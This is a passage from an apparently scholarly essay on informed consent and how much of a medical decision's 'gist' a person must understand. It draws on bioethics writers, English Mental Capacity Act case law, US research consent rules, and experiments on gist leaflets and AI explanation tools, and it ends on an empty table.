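Dougherty reaches a similar result by considering who is responsible for the ignorance. If a surgeon offered a fact and the patient chose not to learn it, she cannot later complain that she consented out of ignorance. We accept something like this when we tick a box saying we have read a contract's terms. Dougherty adds that the terms must be of reasonable length, and that a patient cannot waive everything. Fay may decline to hear what the complications are, but she must know that some are serious, roughly how large the danger is, and that she has alternatives. The office manager's position is weaker than Fay's if she never chose to skip the 40 steps and just assumed that the summary left out nothing important.

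Suppose Fay had gone further and told the surgeon to do whatever he thought best, without asking what it was. In an example from Dougherty, Taylor says, "I'd like to surprise you by doing something to you unannounced", and Cameron agrees. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can reasonably object that the agreement didn't cover it. The permission extends to the rough class of acts Cameron had in mind. Similarly, Fay's open-ended yes covers the usual treatments for her complaint, but not the removal of a healthy organ that the surgeon would like for his research.

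But a surprise can also be something Cameron has never imagined, such as a harmless stroke of the forearm that makes the fingers curl up by themselves. Cameron has arguably consented to that too, despite being unable to picture even the kind of act it was. Because of this case, Dougherty only tentatively accepts the otherwise universal view that valid consent requires a basic grasp of the act. A patient who has no idea what modern surgery can do is in much the same position as Cameron.

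None of these writers discusses Anne, Ellen or Fay, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Anne knows the act but thinks it has no risk | Ellen knows the risk but has the wrong organ | Fay declines the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp and Faden | Not valid | Not valid | Valid only as an exception |
| O'Neill, in her 2003 paper | Valid, if nobody misled her and she could have asked for more | Not valid | Valid, if she can ask for more |
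| Sreenivasan, extended from trials to treatment | Valid, because the operation is in her interest | Not valid | Valid, if she knows roughly what the surgeon will do and it is in her interest |
| Millum and Bromwich | Valid, if the surgeon disclosed the risk properly | Not valid | Valid, if she knows roughly what the surgeon will do |
| Dougherty | Not valid, if a 2% risk of stroke counts as major | Not valid | Valid, if she knows the alternatives and the rough size of the major risks |

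None of these writers accepts Ellen's consent, so they agree that a patient needs the gist of the act. They disagree about the consequences, which Reyna and Hamilton wrote about. Reyna and Hamilton rejected the Leicester patient's consent because he recalled the risk as 0%, but he could meet Millum and Bromwich's standard. A patient who passed Reyna and Hamilton's test of "some risk" could still have given no valid consent if, like Ellen, she had the wrong operation in mind.

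### Whether a low standard invites exploitation

If valid approval requires a patient to understand only the gist of what will be done, someone who wants her approval has little reason to help her understand anything else. He could rush through the risks in language she cannot follow, and her approval would still be valid. This would most harm patients who struggle to understand medical information. Gutmann Koch (2024) raises a similar concern about American law and argues that a physician's duty should include making sure the patient understands the risks, benefits and alternatives.

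Defenders of a low standard reply that the duty to disclose is what protects the person giving approval. In Millum and Bromwich's example, a researcher hides a known risk and so illegitimately controls a volunteer's choice. To avoid this, she must disclose whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear. *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* (2010) ties disclosure even more directly to what a person needs to know to make the decision, an idea close to the same-choice test.

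A form can breach this duty even when it mentions the risk. Millum and Bromwich count it as deception if a form warns that a lumbar puncture causes a passing headache "in rare cases", when up to a third of patients get one. They say the same of a researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, and they think jargon can have a similar effect. Researchers who keep using methods they know fail, when better ones are available, also risk invalidating the consent they get. The evidence on what patients take "rare" to mean therefore bears on the surgeon's duties, even if it doesn't bear on what patients must understand.

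On this account, however, the duty covers only what the researcher knows, so a negligent researcher who has never read about a well-known risk does not invalidate anyone's consent by leaving it out. Millum and Bromwich say that she has breached a separate duty to keep up with her field. Still, limiting the duty to what the researcher knows gives people who want permission some reason not to look too closely at what they are proposing.

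On Dougherty's version, a surgeon cannot rely on a patient's yes if it results from the surgeon's own failure to put the patient in a good position to decide. Dougherty starts from officials who dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian who is hurt taking a short cut through the site. Whether the officials can say that the pedestrian chose to enter depends on whether they publicised the danger. The duty to inform extends to dangers that the person seeking consent could reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who did so in 2000 would have had one. Laziness can also breach this duty. If a researcher doesn't hand out information sheets because she thinks nobody reads them, she has failed her volunteers, even though it would be odd to accuse her of controlling them.

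Some disclosures protect patients without helping them to decide. Researchers may have to declare who funds a study so that outsiders can hold them to account, but a volunteer who skips that page can still give valid consent. Dougherty compares this to a politician who hides a donation that campaign rules require him to declare. A neighbour invites him to dinner, though she would have shunned him had she known. He was wrong to hide the donation, but her invitation is still valid, so he isn't trespassing. A consent form can therefore include more than a patient has to understand. The source of funding would matter to consent, however, if a volunteer strongly objected to working with tobacco companies and the researcher hid that one was paying for the study.

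The reply about disclosure works less well when the patient's mistake is not the surgeon's fault. Suppose Anne's surgeon explains the 2% risk carefully and she answers, "So it's perfectly safe, then." He has told her everything, and if that were all he owed her, he could operate. Hall (2024) explains that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, judges a provider by reasonable efforts to convey understanding, not by what the patient actually understood. Courts cannot easily find out what a patient understood, but Anne's surgeon is better placed to know because he has just heard her answer.

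Dougherty makes the duty depend on such evidence. An information sheet may be enough for an ordinary volunteer in a low-risk study, but once someone has shown that she hasn't understood it, reasonable steps may include talking it through with her. Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion from the duty of care. They imagine Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains it, barely skims the form and asks nothing. They think he may understand enough to give valid consent, but that enrolling him would still be wrong. They recommend sometimes testing volunteers' understanding, and the obligation to make sure of it is stronger when a volunteer has more at stake.

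Once disclosure includes checking understanding and explaining again, it demands nearly as much of the surgeon as Gutmann Koch does. The two standards give different answers when honest efforts to explain fail. If Anne still thought after a third explanation that nothing could go wrong, Millum and Bromwich could accept her approval, subject to the duty of care, but Dougherty could not if a 2% risk of stroke is a major one. However, when nobody can obtain valid consent and waiting is dangerous, Dougherty tells the medic to act in the refugee's best interests, and the same reasoning might well lead Anne's surgeon to operate.

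## What courts and regulators require people to understand

If a patient kept insisting that carotid surgery was perfectly safe, an English surgeon would have to consider whether she had the capacity to decide about it. Judges in England and Wales assess capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. They don't expect people to master the details, but they can be strict about which facts a person must be able to understand. Doctors have to tell patients much more than patients have to understand.

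### The four abilities in section 3

Under section 3 of the Act, a person is able to make a decision only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by talking, signing or any other means. Parliament did not set these requirements high. Someone who can follow an explanation in simple language, or with pictures, meets the first. She need not retain the information for long, so a carotid patient who has forgotten the figure of 2% by evening does not lack capacity for that reason.

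A person also has to retain the information while deciding. *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, a legal commentary from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes a pregnant prisoner, R, whose doctors advised a Caesarean because her baby was growing badly. R could say that the operation meant cutting open her tummy to deliver the baby, which is a fair gist. Mr Justice MacDonald nevertheless found in 2023 that she lacked capacity, because she could not keep the information in mind long enough to weigh it.

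The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding, so a person must be able to understand these as well as the act itself.

Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and whoever disputes this must show that the person more likely than not lacks it. An unwise choice alone is not enough. In the UK Supreme Court judgment *A Local Authority v JB*, Lord Stephens (2021) explains that Parliament chose to judge capacity by how a person decides, rather than by the decision's outcome or the person's status, such as age or diagnosis. Capacity therefore depends broadly on whether the person understands "the general nature and likely consequences" of what they are deciding.

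The inability must also result from an impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain. If Anne has neither, she has capacity, however badly she has misunderstood her surgeon. The Act was designed to determine when other people may take over a decision, not whether an approval was informed. Cases under it still show which facts judges think are essential to making a decision.

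In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, Mr Justice Cobb (2025) repeats a warning from 2004 that judges must not set the test for capacity too high. The case concerned a woman with a mild intellectual disability who chose to be called Stitch in the judgment. In 2023 a psychiatrist advised that Stitch could recognise her relationship with her mother as unhelpful but would struggle to end it, and described this as an unwise decision that she had weighed up. Cobb accepted at the time that Stitch could decide about contact with other people. Staff at her accommodation began to doubt this almost at once, and their doubts brought the case back to him.

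### Salient facts and a broad understanding

The phrase "salient details" comes from a dispute about a teenager with limited intellectual functioning. In *LBL v RYJ and Another*, Mrs Justice Macur (2010) held that a person must understand the salient information but not necessarily all the peripheral detail. The published headnote ties this to the capacity to conduct a lawsuit. According to *LBL v RYJ & VJ*, a case summary from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, everyone agreed that the girl lacked that capacity, and the argument was about her care, education and where she lived. The local authority eventually conceded that it could not show she was unable to make decisions about these matters.

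Mr Justice Jackson (2014) applied a similar standard to major surgery in *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*. The patient, a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia and poorly controlled diabetes, developed gangrene in her right foot in the summer of 2013 and refused an amputation that October. Her doctors disagreed about whether she had the capacity to refuse. One psychologist assessed her in the morning and again in the afternoon, and reached opposite conclusions.

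By the end of January the dead foot had come away, leaving an open wound, and the surgeons again advised amputation, but they changed their minds about where to cut. On 4 February the patient signed a form for an amputation above the knee. Two days later the hospital asked the court to approve one through the knee, and during the hearing it changed the request to one below the knee.

Her own psychiatrist thought she could not weigh the information, because she tended to play down and disbelieve what doctors told her. An independent psychiatrist found that she understood the main benefits and risks of each kind of amputation, including the risk of death. She told him she had "a horror of the whole thing" and that, if she had to have an operation, she wanted a longer leg and a hope of walking. A surgeon who questioned her said that few patients could have given a better account of their medical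 history.

Jackson held that she had capacity. She had to understand the nature, purpose and effects of the treatment, but only in the "broad, general" way expected of the population at large. He remarked that even her doctors would not claim to understand all the information about her case. He saw avoiding the subject or changing her mind as a common way of coping with an awful choice. He also noted that one surgeon had called her recent consent a "window of opportunity", and he warned against treating a patient as capable only when she agrees with her doctors.

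Some of the medical evidence described JB as unable to "fully understand" the information. 39 Essex Chambers' *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* advises treating that phrase as a warning that an assessor is asking too much.

The comparison with the population at large is sensible, but it leaves some doubt about the level of understanding required. The standard could be what most patients actually achieve, in which case it cannot include percentages, which hardly anyone in the Leicester survey remembered. It could also be what we may fairly expect of people, which might be higher. Jackson's explanation, that judges should not ask more of people whose capacity is in doubt than of everyone else, favours the first reading.

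He also asked whether she could decide about surgery on a potentially gangrenous limb, rather than about each type of amputation separately. Otherwise her doctors would have had to reassess her each time they changed the plan, which they had just done twice. *Carrying Out and Recording Capacity Assessments* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2021) takes the same approach, but only where the possible operations carry materially similar risks. That qualification matters because this patient cared a great deal about how much of her leg she kept. Even if she could decide about amputation in general, her signature for an above-knee operation did not give permission for every other kind.

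### The facts a person cannot do without

The Supreme Court's 2021 case was about a different JB, an autistic man of 38 who wanted a sexual relationship. He understood how sex works, that it can cause pregnancy and disease, and that he could refuse it. But he did not accept that a woman could change her mind once she had agreed. When a psychologist asked about withdrawing consent partway through, he said it was too late by then.

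The first judge held that the man had the capacity to consent to sex because it was enough that he understood his own consent. The Court of Appeal described the decision as whether to "engage in" sexual relations rather than whether to "consent to" them, since he wanted to start them and not just respond to someone else's proposal. That decision plainly involved the other person's agreement. The Supreme Court approved the change, so he had to be able to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout.

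This made the standard stricter without requiring more precision. His lawyer objected that consent was too nebulous an idea and pointed to a manual for criminal judges, which lists eight ways to prove its absence. Stephens replied that ordinary people don't carry out such a refined analysis before having sex, and this man didn't need to either. He needed to understand only the gist of consent, but without it he could not decide. The consequence of failing was serious, because the Act allows nobody to consent to sex on another person's behalf.

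Stephens also held that foreseeable consequences include harm to other people, and that understanding matters more when the consequences could be grave. But nobody has to foresee more than people with full capacity do. The relevant facts also depend on the situation. For example, the risk of pregnancy is irrelevant to someone choosing a same-sex partner.

Mrs Justice Lieven (2026), in *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor (Capacity Decisions; Reasons)*, shows how much an assessment of capacity can depend on a single consequence. BW, an autistic woman of 27, was receiving injections of an antipsychotic drug, which seemed to reduce her aggression. When a psychiatrist asked what might happen without it, BW wrote that she got angry and sometimes hit people, that this could lead to arrest and then "prison or mental hospital", and that these were horrible. She also knew that the drug had stopped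 her periods, which mattered to her because she wanted a child. The psychiatrist concluded that she had capacity.

BW understood her choice well by most standards. But her supported accommodation provider had said she would lose her place if she attacked its staff again, and the psychiatrist had not asked her about that. In January 2026 Judge Hilder found that she lacked capacity, and in June Lieven upheld the decision. Lieven held that losing her home was an obvious and direct consequence, and likely to be disastrous for someone with BW's history of homelessness, prison and detention in hospital.

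The psychiatrist's omission is a good reason to distrust his conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that BW could not have understood the point if someone had put it to her. To conclude that she could not, Hilder relied on earlier assessments and on what BW's carers and sister had said. The local authority, which wanted BW to make her own decision, complained that Hilder's reasons were too brief, but Lieven found them sufficient. Mental Capacity Law and Policy adds that a finding of capacity can have consequences as serious as those of a finding of incapacity. Here, a finding of capacity might have left BW without a drug that helped her.

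### Patients who don't believe their doctors

A patient can understand what her doctors say and still think they are wrong. Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with an incurable mitochondrial disease, was fully conscious but depended on a ventilator and dialysis. Her doctors believed she was close to death and proposed palliative care. She refused to accept this and wanted to try an experimental treatment in North America, saying she wanted to "die trying to live".

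In August 2023 Mrs Justice Roberts declared that Sudiksha lacked capacity. Two psychiatrists thought she had capacity, but Roberts reasoned that a patient who does not believe true and reliable information cannot use or weigh it. Sudiksha died the following month. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal set the declaration aside.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who acted for the charity Mind in the appeal, reproduces much of the judgment. Roberts had followed a 2007 ruling that understanding includes belief. Lady Justice King traced that ruling to a misreading of an older case, in which the court had said only that disbelief *may* indicate incapacity. In her view, disbelief was relevant to capacity but did not determine it. According to the official law report, ICLR's *University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust v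 Thirumalesh (decd) and others*, the court also disapproved two later decisions that had treated belief as part of the test.

King did not have to decide what the right test would have shown, because Roberts had also given too little reason for rejecting the experts' view. But King said it would take a great deal to displace the presumption of capacity for a conscious young woman with no identifiable mental illness.

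Here English law is more lenient than Reyna, whose standard requires a gist to correspond to reality. Sudiksha could grasp the gist of her doctors' advice, that she was dying and the treatment would not help, while disagreeing about her prospects. Appelbaum's list of abilities would also count against her, since it includes acknowledging that the facts apply to oneself. The Court of Appeal's position seems better for deciding when to take a choice away from someone. If patients had to believe their doctors, disagreeing with a medical consensus would by itself prove incapacity. But someone who agrees to an operation while disbelieving its risks has not necessarily given informed approval.

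### Whether a salient detail is a gist

The salient facts are the ones a person must understand, and gist concerns how precisely she must understand them. In most of these cases, judges have wanted the person to understand the gist of each salient fact. BW needed to know that she could lose her home, but she did not need to know how many days' notice she would get.

Even so, the list of salient facts can be long. In R's case, MacDonald began from the same "broad, general" standard and asked what an ordinary woman would want to know if her doctor recommended a Caesarean. He identified six kinds of information, covering the reason for the operation, what it involves, and the benefits and risks, to her and her baby, of having it or continuing the pregnancy. His account of what it involves included how long it would take, the extent of the incision, the pain relief and its risks, and the recovery.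 A patient who knew only that the operation was "somewhat risky, but safer than waiting" would lack much of this information.

Assessors therefore have to list the relevant information before they question anyone. 39 Essex Chambers' *LBX v K, L, M* praises a judge for separating relevant from irrelevant information in three kinds of decision, including where to live. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026) collects such lists for the most common health and welfare decisions. Standard lists make assessments more consistent, but an assessor who used only the one for medication could easily have missed the threat to BW's home.

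A salient detail can also be an exact fact. Suppose a man with diabetes wants to leave hospital and manage his own insulin. "I need some insulin each day" is a true gist, but he could die if he acted on it without knowing the dose. Under the same-choice test, the number matters because the vaguer description covers both safe and fatal amounts. Judges don't apply that test. They usually start from what people in general would consider, then adjust for the person's circumstances.

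Gist also leaves out much of what judges look for. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, analysed 131 published judgments from England and Wales and sorted the reasons for finding that someone had or lacked capacity into nine kinds. Each kind concerns an ability:

- to grasp information or concepts
- to imagine or think abstractly
- to remember
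- to appreciate, for instance that a fact applies to oneself
- to value or care about something
- to think a decision through without acting on impulse
- to reason
- to give coherent reasons
- to express a stable preference

Only grasping and remembering mainly involve taking in information. A person could understand every relevant gist and still lack capacity because she could not stop acting on impulse. Published judgments mostly concern hard or contested cases, so a simple failure to understand may decide everyday assessments more often than this list suggests.

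### What doctors must tell patients

English law applies a separate, undemanding test to a capable patient's consent. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), a woman in severe pain had injections near her spine to block the nerves and lost the feeling in one leg. She argued that her consent was invalid because the doctor had not explained this risk. Mr Justice Bristow held that consent is real once a patient knows the nature of the procedure in broad terms. A patient who complains about undisclosed risks must sue in negligence and show that the doctor fell short of his duty and that this caused her harm.

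The duty to disclose has become much stricter since then. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court considered the case of a small woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who were told of the risk would ask for a Caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

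The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The court also said that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical facts she cannot follow.

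The table applies these rules to three of the patients from earlier sections. The verdicts are inferences from the cases, on the assumption that none of these patients has an impairment of the mind or brain.

| Question | Anne heard "2%" but believes the risk is zero | Ellen expects to lose her gall bladder, not part of her liver | Ms Reid, a teacher, heard that a 4% risk to her voice was "very rare" |
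|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have capacity? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is her consent real? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Did the surgeon disclose enough? | Probably, if he corrected her when she called it safe | Not if he never made clear which organ he meant | Probably not |

The legal results come closest to Millum and Bromwich's view. The law has no direct equivalent of Reyna and Hamilton's conclusion about the patient who recalled the risk as 0%. Unless her surgeon did something wrong, Anne has no legal remedy for agreeing to an operation she thought was perfectly safe.

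### Key information in American research

American regulators have tried to put the gist into the consent form. Under the revised Common Rule, which has governed most federally funded research on people since January 2019, a form must begin with a concise presentation of the key information most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. The rule's drafters suggested covering the fact that taking part is voluntary, the study's purpose and what it involves, its main risks, its likely benefits, and the alternatives.

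The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees trials of drugs and medical devices, proposed a matching rule in 2022. In March 2024, it and the office that oversees the Common Rule published draft guidance on choosing and presenting the key information. Unlike the Common Rule, such guidance does not bind researchers, even in its final form.

A short opening followed by the full facts is close to what Reyna and her colleagues recommend. But the rule governs only the consent form, so researchers can comply without checking whether anyone has understood it. They also decide which information is key, so a volunteer who reads only the opening could miss a fact that would have made her refuse.

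## Experiments on whether people can be given the gist

The American rule on key information will help volunteers only if they understand the short opening that researchers write for them. Several teams have given people the gist of a medical decision, or of an automated system's output, and tested the effect. Most people do well on coarse questions, but the results depend heavily on the test.

### Ways of testing for gist

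The Leicester researchers could mark recall easily by asking patients for percentages and comparing the answers with what the surgeons had said. Gist is harder to mark because a patient can express it in many ways. Researchers can ask a broad question with coarse answers, such as no, low, medium or high risk. They can also ask which of two risks is greater, or ask for an explanation in the patient's own words, as Appelbaum advises doctors to do.

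*Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* describes a randomised trial that used the first two methods. Each participant read a report on a fictional woman whose test had found a harmful change in the *BRCA1* gene. Three questions tested whether participants had the gist: that her risk of breast cancer was raised, that her risk of ovarian cancer was too, and that breast cancer was the more likely of the two. The researchers measured verbatim knowledge separately and asked participants how well they thought they had understood.

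People can answer coarse questions correctly for the wrong reasons. Someone who skipped the report and assumed that a positive genetic test is always bad news would probably get both questions about raised risk right. Guessing also works better on coarse questions, since guesses on true-or-false statements are right half the time, while hardly anyone would guess 22%. An explanation in the patient's own words is much harder to fake, but somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, and a patient who has understood may still explain it badly.

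A stricter standard can make the same people look far less well informed. *iKNOW* reports a randomised trial of an online counselling tool for 217 women with harmful variants of *BRCA1* or the related gene *BRCA2*. The researchers compared each woman's estimate of her cancer risk with a calculated one. Six months after counselling, 30.7% of the women in the group with the tool understood their breast cancer risk correctly, against 14.7% in the control group. The tool seems to have helped, but about seven in ten women in that group still had their risk wrong. Many of them may have known that their risk was far above average, which was all the questions about the fictional woman required.

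### A leaflet on bowel cancer screening

The fullest medical study of gist materials comes from England, where the health service posted people aged 60 to 74 a kit every two years to test for hidden blood in the stool (the FOB test). People did not normally speak to a health professional unless an abnormal result led to a further examination, so they had to decide whether to take the test from the written information. The standard booklet ran to 16 pages.

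Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013) wrote a much shorter leaflet that a child of about ten could read, described in *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening information leaflet*. They attached a plain label to each important number, as in "most people [98 out of 100]", and cut whatever they judged inessential.

In the trial that followed, Smith, Raine and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge*, randomised 4,452 people aged 45 to 59 at four general practices in the north of England, three of them in deprived areas. Everyone received a mock screening invitation with the standard booklet, and half also received the leaflet. Participants then marked nine statements "true", "false" or "don't know". The researchers counted five correct answers as adequate knowledge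 of the gist.

Adequate knowledge was found in 95.2% of people with the leaflet and 90.9% of those with only the booklet, so the leaflet nearly halved the share who fell short. But the average scores were very close, at 7.81 and 7.59 out of nine, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The threshold of five was also low, since a person who guessed "true" or "false" for every statement would reach it half the time.

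The results for individual statements are more informative than the total score. The leaflet helped most with the statement that people aged 60 to 74 are sent the test, which 86.7% got right with the leaflet and 79.0% without it. That fact is useful but not central to the decision. The leaflet helped less with the main benefit, that taking the test lowers the risk of dying from bowel cancer (89.3% against 85.7%). It made almost no difference to how many people knew that the test can miss bowel cancer (68.5% against 68.4%).

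Almost all the people with the leaflet had "adequate" knowledge, yet nearly a third did not know that the test can miss a cancer. That fact is the kind of categorical gist Reyna and Hamilton cared about. Someone who believes that a clear result rules out cancer is like Anne, who thought her operation carried no risk. They may also ignore bleeding that they should see a doctor about.

Smith and his colleagues had expected the leaflet to help most with people who struggle with numbers. To identify them, they asked which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is the biggest risk. About 35% answered wrongly and another 10% left the question blank. Across both groups, 89.0% of these people had adequate knowledge, against 96.6% of the rest, and the leaflet did not significantly narrow the gap. However, among the less numerate people who had both documents, more said they had read the leaflet (84.5%)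 than the booklet (72.2%).

The leaflet did not change what people intended to do. About three-quarters of each group said they would definitely take the test. Smith and colleagues had hoped for an increase, but the lack of one is not a failure for consent, because people can understand an offer better and still give the same answer. There was also little room for change, since nearly everyone who replied was already inclined to take the test.

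Only 22% of the people invited returned a usable questionnaire, and they tended to live in better-off neighbourhoods than non-respondents, so understanding in the general population is probably lower. The trial also did not test how people would manage with the gist alone, since nobody received the leaflet without the booklet. Nine in ten passed with the booklet alone. More people passed than said they had read everything they were sent, so some must have already known the answers or picked them up from reading part of the material.

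### Changes in behaviour and in reading

Smith and colleagues cite two earlier randomised trials as evidence that teaching based on fuzzy-trace theory improves comprehension and has lasting effects on health. Reyna and Mills tested a course for 734 adolescents, and Wolfe and colleagues tested BRCA Gist, a computer tutor about genetic breast cancer risk.

Reyna and Mills's course changed what teenagers said they did and intended to do, but those reports are a poor measure of informed consent. A teenager might put off having sex because the teacher was persuasive, or because her friends took the same course, without understanding the risk any better. Another might understand the risk much better and decide it was worth taking.

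In *The Influence of Verbatim Versus Gist Formatting on Younger and Older Adults’ Information Acquisition*, Nolte, Loeckenhoff and Reyna (2020) measured how much information people chose to read before choosing health insurance. In a laboratory, 68 younger and 66 older adults looked up information presented once as exact numbers and once as descriptions such as "extremely poor" or "good". The two age groups looked at similar amounts in both formats, although the researchers had expected older adults to look at less than younger adults when the information was numerical. Older adults looked at more information when it was presented as descriptions than as numbers.

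This fits the theory's claim that people come to prefer gist as they age, and it suggests older patients may be more willing to read information in that form. They may not understand their options any better afterwards, however. A plan labelled "good" may be good for a healthy man of 30 but bad for a woman of 75 who takes six medicines, and she would not learn this by reading more labels of that kind.

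### Explaining a system and making sense of its output

David Broniatowski, an engineer who has written with Reyna, uses fuzzy-trace theory to distinguish explainability from interpretability, which designers of automated systems often confuse. A system is explainable to a user if she can say how it produced its output, and interpretable if she can make sense of that output. For example, if a system scores a forecasting model at 0.66, a user might know exactly how to calculate the score but not whether it is good enough for her purposes. Or she might know that it is too low without knowing how to calculate it.

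In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) looked for this distinction in users' experience. They asked 43 people to try a system that builds predictive models automatically and then rate it on a long questionnaire. A factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, put "I can make sense of the results" and "I can explain how the system got them" in different groups. The two groups had a modest correlation of 0.33.

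These results all came from people's ratings of themselves, and half of the 86 people recruited never finished testing a system. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, a later study of 205 people by Gleaves and Broniatowski, also found a much weaker separation, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two ratings. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one comes from statistical factors and the later one from averaged scores. Still, the distinction seems clearer in principle than in people's reports of their own understanding.

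The later study also tested whether a tutorial on the gist improves people's judgment. Participants used Information Tracer, a tool that reports how a web page has spread on social media, and judged whether somebody had spread the page as part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculates its numbers. Half also received a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what each number meant. For example, they read that a page spread widely on several platforms might belong to a campaign, and that most pages score 1 or lower on this measure.

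Each participant judged whether one of three pages was part of a campaign by rating statements from −3 (strong disagreement that it was) to +3 (strong agreement). The averages below are calculated from the coefficients that Gleaves and Broniatowski report.

| What the tool's numbers indicated | Tutorial on the numbers only | Tutorial on the numbers and their gist |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | −0.86 | −1.43 |
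| Possible coordination | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Definite coordination | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Giving people the gist doubled the gap in ratings between the first page and the last, from about one point to about two. The effect was small, explaining roughly 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not, and none of the three changes was statistically significant by itself. Even people who had the gist gave the page with every sign of a campaign an average of only 0.60, below mild agreement (+1).

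They also rated the doubtful page almost as highly as the clear one. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, because at the categorical level both pages show some sign of coordination. This result might be good enough for a tool that only flags pages for a second look, but it would be worse if a user had to decide which pages to take down.

The experiment does not separate the effect of gist from the effect of extra information. "The Bottom Line" contained facts that the basic tutorial lacked, such as why the measure matters. A dry list of the same facts might have worked just as well. People who read both tutorials also had more to read, and the researchers could not track how long they spent reading.

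The gist tutorial improved people's judgments but did not significantly raise their ratings of how well they could make sense of the output. Self-reported experience was misleading, since people who claimed more experience with data science tended to score worse on a numeracy test and to copy down the tool's numbers less accurately.

### Summaries from a conversational assistant

An assistant can supply the gist while people are deciding. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, built one on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Participants chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time. Two groups could type notes to the assistant and ask it to summarise them. One group's summaries gave the essential meaning of the notes and the main contrast between the options, while the other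 group's kept the details. A third group had no assistant.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with 54 people. In the second, participants started each choice with 120 points, lost three for each fact they uncovered, and gained 50 for choosing the better option. People chose more accurately with the assistant, by an estimated 0.18 on a scale from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Gist and detailed summaries did equally well overall, but gist summaries did better when the important facts appeared in random order, which is when readers most need help putting them together.

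Gist summaries also made people more confident in their information than detailed summaries did, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Some of this extra confidence may have been unwarranted, since the two kinds of summary led to equally accurate choices on average. More confident participants also tended to finish the experiment with fewer points (*r* = −0.42).

Quan and Chin suggest that gist summaries also help people to stop searching at the right moment, but their evidence is weak. In the second experiment, 44.4% of people with gist summaries and 41.7% of those with detailed ones stopped within the range the researchers considered best, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated how easily they had understood and combined the facts, but the researchers didn't test whether they had.

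The participants were also better placed than the office manager to notice if the assistant's summary left something out. They had read the facts and written notes on them, which the assistant then summarised, while she has not opened the plan and has only its summary.

### Predicting an AI without knowing its rule

Someone who has grasped how a system behaves should be able to predict what it will do and say why. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and found that people can have one without the other.

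The 200 participants looked at jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The AI classified each curve by one short stretch, which held either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). Other peaks and valleys of similar size made this stretch hard to spot, so a coloured overlay marked it. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

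The 51 participants whose overlay marked exactly the right stretch predicted 69% of the AI's decisions on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They were split between people who had worked something out and people who were close to guessing. Among those whose overlay covered only about half of the right stretch, the average was 52.5%, and hardly anyone did better than chance.

Of the 51 people with a correct overlay, 23 predicted at least 16 of the last 20 decisions. Someone guessing would do that about six times in a thousand, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something real. But when asked for the rule, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern, such as the general trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern.

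Baer and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and note that abstract shapes are hard to describe. Some of the nine may have understood the rule but described it badly. Others may have learned to respond to the shape under the overlay without noticing what they were doing, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

Appelbaum's test, in which the patient explains things in her own words, would fail about half of these successful predictors, while a test of prediction would pass them all, including people with a false idea of what the AI was doing. A false idea can cause no errors on 20 curves of the same kind and then badly mislead someone on a new kind. For example, someone who thinks the AI follows the general trend will be confident and wrong when she applies that idea to a rising curve whose marked stretch contains a valley.

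Asking people whether they understood would have been a worse measure of understanding than either test. With a fully correct overlay, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least accurate overlay, 37% agreed, although as a group they predicted barely better than chance. People's ratings of their understanding bore little relation to how well they predicted unless the overlay was fully correct.

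### When the designer of the gist also writes the test

If Dr Feng had written a leaflet for thyroid patients, it would have told them that damage to the voice is very rare, and a test of the leaflet might well have counted agreement with that statement as correct. Ms Reid would have passed. A test like this measures whether readers agree with the designer, and if the designer's gist is wrong, readers who pay closer attention will be more misled.

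The table gives the main measure in each study and the standard that the researchers used to judge the answers.

| Study | Main measures | What made an answer right |
|---|---|---|
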